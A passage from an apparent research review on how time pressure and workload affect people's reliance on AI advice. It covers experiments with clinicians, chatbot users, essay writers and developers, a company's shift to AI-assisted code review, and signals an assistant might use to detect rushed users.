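In the remaining experiment, 26 general practitioners each prescribed for 20 invented patients, before and after seeing advice that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases, or about 27. But only 156 cases came with wrong advice, so the doctors abandoned a right answer in about 17% of the cases where the advice could have misled them.

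The doctors' trust in the system, their confidence and the difficulty of the case affected how often they changed their answers. Less experienced doctors changed their answers more often, but did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one at a higher rate. All the doctors had to answer before seeing the advice, a form of cognitive forcing that may have made them more careful than usual.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

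Rosbach and colleagues ran the kind of test that Goddard had planned. Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are unreliable if there are too few. Counting cells is more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so they judge by eye. The researchers recruited 28 people who do this work: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

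Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since 25% is the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. A negative consultation therefore meant that a participant who had estimated correctly alone switched to an incorrect estimate with the AI, whose own estimate was also incorrect.

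| | No limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error in negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The time limit put participants under pressure, since it made their unaided estimates worse. When they used the AI, the limit worsened their estimates less, and that smaller effect could have been due to chance. Overall, participants made smaller errors with the AI than without it.

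The AI improved the experts' average estimate, but it looks less helpful when judged by the 25% threshold. Experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, and in 38 of those cases, more than half, they had been right before.

Those 38 negative consultations are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI. As in Goddard's experiment, the share is higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. The 7% rate was the same with and without the time limit, which is the study's main evidence against the idea that hurry makes people accept more bad advice. But with so few cases, the true rate under the limit could plausibly be about four percentage points higher or lower.

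Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent, but their evidence for the greater severity is weak. In negative consultations, the error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent suggests that chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. The researchers present the comparison as descriptive only.

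The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant, but it depends on an unusual measure. To avoid values outside the range from 0 to 1, the researchers used a modified weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

In the earlier example, a person who moved from 40 to 60 after advice of 20 had a weight of −1. This formula gives 20 / (40 + 20) = 0.33, so any change, even one away from the advice, counts as some reliance. Less consistent estimates could therefore raise the figure on their own, as with the sleepless students in the experiment by Häusser and colleagues.

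A second analysis gives some support to the researchers' reading. It estimated how well the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure each predicted the final answer. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the time limit to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This method takes account of direction, but inconsistency can distort it too, because a hasty first estimate is a poorer guide to what the expert thinks.

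*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the reliance figure for negative consultations alone. It was 0.58 without the time limit and 0.65 with it, again from 19 cases each.

Even if the experts relied more on the AI when hurried, that may have been sensible. The AI reduced their average error by about 3.1 points under the time limit and 1.8 points without it, although this difference could also have been due to chance. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it made them feel confident.

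The researchers note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with 60 samples to finish can spend longer on a difficult one and make up the time on others, which the participants in this study could not do.

### Harder prescriptions and interruptions

Lyell and colleagues varied workload instead of time in their prescribing experiment. The 120 medical students had to prescribe three drugs in simple cases and eight in complex ones, and a dose calculation interrupted some of the simple cases.

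| | Missed the dangerous drug, no software | Missed it, faulty software | Left out a safe drug after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Neither complexity nor interruptions made students follow the faulty software more. Most of the differences were in the opposite direction, though chance could explain all of them. The faulty software did harm in every condition.

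The study found no effect of workload, but this does not show that workload is harmless. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect differences of about 25 percentage points between faulty software and no software, so they could have missed a smaller effect of workload. Even in simple cases, students using the faulty software missed nearly four in five of the dangerous drugs, which left little room for the figure to rise.

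Participants could also spend longer on the complex cases. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, reports a median time of 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one. A doctor with a queue of patients may not have the extra time. The experiment therefore tested harder work without a deadline, whereas doctors in a busy clinic usually face harder work and time pressure together.

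The later analysis used a log of when students opened the drug reference. When they opened it, they spent about 34% of their time on a simple case reading it, and 20% on a complex one. Based on the median times, that is about one minute per case for both types. Complex cases had eight drugs instead of three, so the time per drug fell from about 18 seconds to about 8. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that students spent a fixed amount of time checking, regardless of the number of drugs.

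The alerts also reduced checking. Students spent 34% of their time on the reference when they had no software and 27% when they had faulty software. Those who did not open the relevant page were more likely to make the error. But 45.9% of the students who read the reference on a drug with a false alert still left the drug out, although the page contradicted the alert. In the earlier inequality, this makes d, the share of errors that a check caught, about 0.54.

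Another analysis of the same students found that those who missed the dangerous drug experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught it. As with Skitka's students, the task may have felt easier to those who skipped the checking, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that overloaded people over-rely on software. If a hospital asked its doctors how busy they felt, those who checked least might therefore report the lightest load.

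### Doctors given wrong advice

Other experiments compare the effects of right and wrong advice. They provide necessary background by showing how easily wrong advice can mislead clinicians. However, they do not compare hurried clinicians with unhurried ones, so they provide no evidence about the effect of time or workload.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to ordinary clinic conditions. In this study, 259 primary care doctors and medical students viewed 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each, first without advice and then with advice from a fictitious AI. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images the AI got right, and fell from 41% to 25% on the three it got wrong. Thirty seconds may have felt short, but everyone had the same limit in both rounds, so the study can't show whether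 time pressure made participants rely more on the AI.

The study's counts also show how well participants told good advice from bad when it contradicted their own answer:

- When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they ended with a wrong answer in 174 of 322 cases, or 54%.
- When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they ended with the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases, or 51%.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. They still did better overall because the AI was usually right. The three images it got wrong were harder than average, so participants had good reason to doubt their own answers.

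Experience protects somewhat against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

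In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. One group's model gave advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice, although all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

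Physicians may sense that advice is poor without being able to correct for it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's output. When the output was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. Yet they tended to rate such output neutrally or negatively. An unchanged answer does not necessarily indicate harm, because the physician may have ignored the model. The estimated size of the effect is extremely uncertain.

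The difficulty of checking an AI's output seems to matter more consistently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an AI more when its output was harder to verify. It also describes a simulation in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their unaided level.

These problems also occur with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A rushed junior doctor might be just as likely to accept a bad suggestion from a senior colleague as from an AI.

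### Errors left in drafted messages

Participants in the diagnosis experiments had to make a judgement, whereas a doctor with a drafted message only has to press "send". Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether primary care doctors would notice errors in such drafts. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts with no edits, and between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal with each error.

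The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The reported figures imply that only about 20 doctors took part. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, but most of the doctors missed each error, so a few careless individuals can't explain the problem.

If doctors missed about 67% of the errors but sent only about 40% of the faulty drafts unedited, then in roughly a quarter of cases they edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps softening a phrase or adding a greeting. A hospital that treated editing as proof of checking would count those messages as safe.

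The simulation shows that doctors miss errors in drafts, but it doesn't show whether busier doctors miss more. To test that, researchers would have to give some doctors a longer queue or less time with the same drafts.

### What hospital records would need to show

Hospital software already records much of what researchers would need to study this in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used such records from a New York health system. The AI drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more to read. Their use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the developers improved the AI's instructions.

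That rise shows how acceptance rates can be misread, since staff may use more drafts because the drafts have improved. The overall rate for October 2023 to August 2024 also does not show whether staff used more drafts on crowded days.

Comparing acceptance rates on busy and quiet days would not show whether workload makes clinicians rely more on AI drafts, because the mix of messages they answer may also change. Suppose a clinician uses half of the drafts for simple messages and a tenth of those for difficult ones. On a quiet day the clinician answers ten of each and uses six drafts out of 20, or 30%. On a busy day the same clinician answers 20 simple messages, leaves the difficult ones for tomorrow and uses ten drafts, or 50%. The acceptance rate rises by 20 percentage points, although the clinician is no more likely to use the draft for a given kind of message.

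A convincing field study would compare how the same clinician handles similar messages when the queue is long and when it is short. It would record the hour of the shift, the number of patients seen, the time spent on each draft and whether the clinician opened the patient's record. Independent reviewers would also have to grade a sample of the drafts and the replies sent, without knowing how busy the clinician had been. The same approach would work for AI-drafted notes if patients agreed to have their consultations recorded.

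Researchers can count how often clinicians accept errors in real care, as they have with older technology. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heartbeat or prevent clots. If the number of patients waiting were also recorded with each trace, researchers could compare how often clinicians accepted a wrong reading when the department was busy and when it was quiet.

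## Chatbots and coding assistants under a deadline

In most of the experiments described so far, the aid showed its advice whether or not the person wanted it, but someone using a chatbot has to decide to ask, wait for the answer and choose how much of it to use. A deadline could affect each of these steps differently. A hurried person might ask more often to save effort, or less often because asking takes time.

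### Reasoning problems in thirty seconds

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven reworded problems of this kind to 485 people. Participants could consult ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked on six of the problems. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. A countdown gave 228 participants 30 seconds per problem, while the others had no time limit.

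| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Right answers, chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Right answers, no chatbot (one problem) | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit did put people under pressure, since it made them much less accurate when they worked alone. But they did not open the chatbot more often or follow its wrong answers more often. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with a true rise of about five percentage points in following wrong answers, but not with one as large as the 18-point rise that Swaroop and colleagues found with the alien puzzles.

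The time it takes to ask may explain part of the difference. The alien-puzzle solvers found the recommendation already beside the puzzle, so accepting it saved time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to consult the chatbot, read its reply and enter an answer within 30 seconds, and for a short problem, asking the chatbot may take as long as working out the answer alone.

The researchers' scoring of unfinished problems could also hide an effect of the time limit. They counted a problem as wrong if time ran out, so someone who was about to copy the chatbot's answer presumably did not count as following it. If, for example, one in ten consultations under the limit ended this way, the people who did answer would have followed about 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 74.6% without a limit.

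The time limit may have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Participants without a limit followed right answers slightly more often than wrong ones (d′ of about 0.19), while hurried participants followed wrong answers slightly more often (d′ of about −0.14). A negative d′ is plausible here because the wrong answers were the ones that look right at first glance.

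### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave's central idea is "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool for part of a task but keep thinking about the result. They also treat AI as a "System 3" that people can use alongside fast and slow thinking, or instead of both.

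Their first experiment, which had no deadline, compared 121 people working alone with 238 who could consult the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

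The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach unaided, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Across all problems, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and people consulted the chatbot on about 53% of those problems. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people consulted it (14.3 / 0.528). This assumes that, working alone, they would have done as well on those problems as on the others, but they may have consulted the chatbot on the ones they found hardest.

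The answers alone also can't show how much thinking took place. A person who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot agree would give the same answer as someone who copied the chatbot's without reading it. "Surrender" describes a state of mind, but the experiments measured it by whether people gave the chatbot's wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave predicted that time pressure would increase reliance on the chatbot, and they list it among the conditions that make surrender likely. The second experiment does not support this if surrender means following wrong answers. About three-quarters of the people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer even when they had unlimited time, so removing a deadline would not be enough to prevent this kind of overreliance.

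A pooled analysis of all three experiments gives a different impression. Under the time limit, people who consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than usual. Shaw and Nave found that the odds of following the wrong chatbot rather than correcting it were about three times as high under the limit. This result only just reached statistical significance, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to tenfold.

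That comparison leaves out the people who rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one. They made up 13.8% of cases under the limit, about 8 points more than usual. Much of the apparent rise in surrender may therefore come from people who distrusted the chatbot but had no time to solve the problem themselves. In ordinary work, they would be safer than people who accepted the error. For example, a pharmacist who doubts a suggested dose but can't calculate the right one can still hold the prescription.

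Hurried people also had more to gain from the chatbot. Shaw and Nave compared 315 participants who used it at least twice with 170 who used it once or never:

| Right answers | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| People who rarely or never used it | 51.5% | 34.0% |

These figures imply how accurate the chatbot must be for frequent users to do as well as the others. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, frequent users under the time limit break even when 71.3*a* + 12.1(1 − *a*) = 34.0, so *a* = 0.37. Without the limit, the break-even share is 0.52. A chatbot that was right 45% of the time would therefore have made people under the time limit more accurate and people without it less accurate. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways,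 but the calculation shows why a deadline can make it reasonable to consult a fairly poor assistant.

### Rewards and feedback

In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Of 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

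Participants with rewards and feedback followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 80.0% in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% rather than 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3), not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. In the earlier inequality for checking, a reward raises the loss from a mistake, while feedback corrects the user's estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Participants without feedback had no direct way to discover that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Few workplaces can supply such feedback, because nobody knows at once whether a report or a diagnosis was right. The researchers did not combine rewards and feedback with a time limit, so it is unclear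 whether a hurried person could use them as well.

### Essays in ten minutes or thirty

Much work with chatbots is open-ended, with no single right answer to accept or reject. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company that had polluted the town's water was offering to help with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

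The researchers gave people either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot study without a time limit had taken about 20 minutes on average, so the 10-minute limit was tight. Some participants could use a chatbot that had access to all the documents, and the researchers varied when it was available. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

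| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Zhi and colleagues found that people who had a chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. They conclude that early access helps under time pressure and does harm when there is plenty of time.

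The evidence that the chatbot's value depends on the time available is stronger than the evidence for its effect at either time limit alone. With 10 minutes, people with early access did significantly better than those who got the chatbot at the end, but not significantly better than those who never had it. Late access may have been a hindrance, since it came with just over three minutes left, and 38% of that group reported using the chatbot little or not at all. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed by a statistically significant amount.

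The clearest difference is that extra time helped people more when they had no chatbot. Those without one scored about three points higher with 30 minutes than with 10, while those who had it throughout gained only 1.2 points. People without it also came up with about two more arguments of their own. People who had it from the start added almost none to those the chatbot had given them, even if they lost access after 10 minutes and had another 20 minutes with only the documents.

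With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also read less, looking at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it. They later remembered the main point of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people without the chatbot. They were also worse at judging which sources were trustworthy (34% correct versus 44%).

This counts against the idea that people fail to check AI output mainly because they lack time. The inequality predicts that people will check more when time is less scarce, but these participants had 20 extra minutes and still consulted few of the original documents. Perhaps they thought the chatbot had already covered everything important, since a good summary can make the sources seem less worth opening even when there is time to read them.

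In their tests, Zhi and colleagues found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants probably saw few mistakes. The experiment therefore does not show whether hurried people accept more errors. Relying on such a chatbot under time pressure was a sensible way to cover more of the material, but people risked considering only the arguments it mentioned.

It is also unclear whether hurried people copied more. Of those who had the chatbot throughout a 10-minute session, 26% said they had put its text directly into their essays, compared with at most 13.5% of those who had 30 minutes. But among people whose essays overlapped with the chatbot's answers, the overlap covered about half of the words in both groups.

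People who got the chatbot near the end of the 30 minutes used it differently. They had already written most of an essay, and many asked the chatbot to confirm their view or list points for and against it. Their essays had about as many arguments as those of people who never had the chatbot, but were less one-sided. Eight of these 48 participants had given only arguments against the offer before they got the chatbot, and then added an average of about two in favour.

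### Developers with one hour or four

Programmers can hand an AI anything from a single line to a whole application, so how often they accept its suggestions does not show how much work they delegate. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose a measure based on the number of steps the AI saves. They record a developer's keystrokes, clicks and screen, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then lists the steps an average person would have needed without AI.

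If *n* is the number of steps the developer actually took and *m* is the estimated number without AI, then:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose a developer takes ten steps, two of them with AI. If each of those two would have taken five steps by hand, the job would have taken 8 + 10 = 18 steps without AI. The score is the fraction of steps the AI saved, which here is (18 − 10) / 18 = 0.44.

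To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a timer for work breaks or a tool for planning projects. Half had one hour and half had four, and all could use any AI tools they liked.

| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 |
| AI output reused directly | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| AI output rejected | 15.6% | 22.8% |
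| Steps with AI | 17 | 18 |
| Steps without AI | 132 | 157 |

The difference in offloading scores was statistically significant. Developers with one hour did not turn to AI more often than those with four, so counting uses would have missed the difference. They seem to have handed over larger pieces of work. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that each step with AI saved them about seven steps, compared with about four for developers with four hours.

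These savings are estimates. Twenty of the developers rated some of the imagined steps from their own sessions and found about 85% of them at least passable as a way to do the job by hand. The model's estimate of how many steps a large piece of work would have taken could still be wrong, and such errors would matter most for the developers who delegated most.

A more basic problem is that the study assumed time pressure increases reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues cited earlier experiments, including those by Rice, Swaroop, Haduong and Hua, as robust evidence of this effect, and reasoned that a valid measure should give higher scores to the developers with one hour. Equal scores would have given them reason to doubt the measure rather than the effect. But the earlier evidence is mixed, so the assumption is weaker than they suggest.

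The study also used several older measures of reliance, including the number of exchanges with the AI, the share of time spent using it and the share of the final code that came from it. None of them differed significantly between the groups. Padmakumar and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure is more sensitive, but it could also be evidence that the deadline had little effect. With only 20 developers in each group, the older measures could easily have missed a real difference. For example, the share of code from AI was 15% in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour group, a difference that could be due to chance.

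The study can't show whether the extra delegation was unsafe. Reusing code directly is a good way to save time if the code works, and the researchers did not plant faults in the AI's output, count the errors that developers accepted, or report how many bugs the finished applications contained.

They did test whether developers understood what they had built, with ten questions each about the code. This matters for safety because people who don't understand their own program will have trouble finding its faults. Across all 40 developers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was weak (−0.15). It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a cluster of developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code well, but removing the people who least fit a pattern will always make it look stronger. Several developers in that cluster said they had used AI for features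 they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work with it in a long exchange. The way people delegate may therefore matter as much to their understanding as the amount they delegate.

### What workers say about lack of time

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, about when they think critically while using generative AI. The workers said lack of time was one of the things that stopped them from checking its output. According to Zhi and colleagues, the survey also found that people more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more.

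Both findings fit the inequality for checking. When time is short, each minute of checking is harder to spare, and users who are confident in the AI expect it to be wrong less often. But the survey shows only what people believe about their own habits. In the essay experiment, participants with and without the chatbot rated their own critical thinking about the same, although their essays differed. Lack of time is also easier to admit than lack of interest. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong answers they saw even without a time limit, so some workers who blame their deadlines might not check more if they had more time.

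### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers a goal of doubling their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, but reached that level only in the tenth month after the announcement. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

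This is not an experiment on deadlines. A twelve-month target differs from a countdown, and the whole company received it on the same day, so there was no comparison group without one. Little changed when the company announced the goal, but output rose as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. They did not work much longer, as their active days rose only from about 14 to 15 a month.

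The extra workload fell mainly on reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and dealt with the rest quickly. A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it, just as a programmer may have read an agent's command before approving it. But if reviewers had been as careful as before, comments should have increased along with the number of changes.

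The share of code changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of changes also roughly tripled, so the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold.

The fall in human review was partly company policy. Late in the period, the company began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the fall does not measure how carefully overloaded people behave. The policy may have been reasonable if the AI reviewers catch most faults and leave people free to study the riskiest changes, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such systems.

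Reviewers seem to have been no less careful with AI-written code than with other code. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same developer. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. Human review became less common for all changes, both AI-written and human-written.

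Public projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and that rate stayed steady as AI tools spread. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Their colleagues may have the most trouble keeping up with reviews, but the figures do not measure how busy anyone was.

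### What reverted changes can miss

A steady rate of reversions is reassuring in one respect, because if rushed developers had been merging code that plainly did not work, their colleagues would have had to undo a lot of it. He et al. read it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A reversion requires somebody to notice the fault and decide to undo the whole change. If *p* is the share of merged changes with a serious fault and *q* is the share of those that someone finds and reverts, then:

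reversion rate = *p* × *q*

Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault and developers revert half of these, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share with a fault rises to 6% but developers revert only a third of them, the revert rate is still 2%. Both shifts could happen when code gets less review, because reviewers catch fewer faults before the merge and fewer people know the code well enough to recognise them afterwards.

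Some faults also rarely lead developers to revert a change. A security hole may cause no harm until an attacker finds it. Badly organised code that works will slow down later developers without giving anyone a reason to remove it. When a fault does appear, developers often correct it with another change instead of reverting the original, especially if newer code depends on the faulty part.

He and colleagues looked for such corrections. After developers took up AI, they made 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many changes overall. The larger rise in bug fixes could mean more faults, but AI also makes old faults easier to fix, and the researchers had no records of when each fault arose. In a closer test, developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change. They were also about five points more likely to submit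 a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. The test would miss any fault that a different developer fixed or that took longer than two weeks to appear.

Rapid growth in the number of changes can also hide faults. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in one month and 2,000 in the next, 2% of changes are faulty, and each faulty change takes a month to come to light. In the second month, developers will revert the 20 faulty changes from the first month, which is 1% of the 2,000 changes merged that month. The reversion rate will appear to have halved, even though the quality of the code has not changed. In this company, much of the growth came in the last few months of the study, so slow-developing faults in the newest code had little time to appear.

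The company now merges about three times as many changes as before. Even if the share with serious faults has stayed the same, its customers face about three times as many such faults.

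## How an assistant could detect a rushed or overloaded user

An assistant that could tell when a user was checking its output too little could intervene only then. Software can record many possible signs of this, from the user's mention of a deadline to their eye movements. The more intrusive signals have not proved clearly more accurate.

### Hurry, overload and careless acceptance

An assistant can only detect hurry by comparing the time the user has with the time the task needs. Detecting overload requires knowing about everything else the user is doing, much of which happens away from the screen. Detecting careless acceptance requires comparing how much the user checked with how much harm an error could do, since a five-second glance may be enough for a birthday message but too little for a prescription.

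A detector of hurry, overload or tiredness can fail badly at detecting unsafe reliance. Shaw and Nave's participants followed about three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers even without a time limit, so a perfect detector of hurry would have missed those participants. A detector of overload might warn the wrong people, because in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, the students who missed the dangerous drug experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught it. A detector of tiredness has the same problem, because Reichenbach's sleepless students checked more than rested ones.

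### Stated deadlines and fast replies

The least intrusive signal is what the user types. If someone writes that they need a summary in ten minutes, the assistant learns of the deadline without collecting extra data. But many hurried people never mention a deadline, and someone who does may not be rushed, since ten minutes is plenty for a task that takes three.

The assistant can also ask the user questions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesised that the trust a user reports after one decision would predict whether they accept the AI's next recommendation, with highly trusting users accepting more wrong advice and distrustful users rejecting more right advice. The paper contrasts this with Swaroop and colleagues' use of probe questions to predict overreliance. Both methods try to predict overreliance itself rather than detect hurry, but answering questions takes time that a hurried user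 may not have.

Reply time takes none of the user's time to collect. The software records when an output appeared and when the user accepted it, then works out how fast the user must have read:

implied reading speed = words in the output / minutes before acceptance

A user who accepts a 400-word draft after ten seconds can't have read it all, because that would mean reading 2,400 words a minute, about ten times a typical speed. They may not have needed to if they only wanted one line of it. A long delay is even harder to interpret, because the user may have spent it on the phone.

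A user's speed is some evidence of overreliance. In the alien-puzzle experiments, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied more were quicker on average. Part of this link is inevitable, since accepting an answer takes less time than working one out. But because people differed consistently in how much they overrelied, an assistant might do better to learn a user's habits than to judge each acceptance separately. A personality questionnaire would probably add little, since the correlations between overreliance and personality traits were only marginal.

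### Unedited copying and other behaviour with a chatbot

Software can also record what a user pastes and whether they change it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied this and other behaviour in 77 people. Participants did three kinds of task with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible mistakes:

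- They ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving in a desert or on the moon, and the chatbot gave them a wrong ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and the chatbot's summary altered 11 facts.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the researchers prepared 20 false details for the chatbot to give, such as wrong admission prices.

Each task had a 15-minute limit. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the final answer. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

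The researchers cut the logs into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar ones. This produced 154 groups, of which they kept 54 whose overreliance scores held up in a separate part of the data. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly high or low. They identified five patterns:

| Behaviour | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less | Task |
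|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Trip |
| Starting | Did not show this pattern | Read the task closely first | Summary, trip |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone | Ranking |
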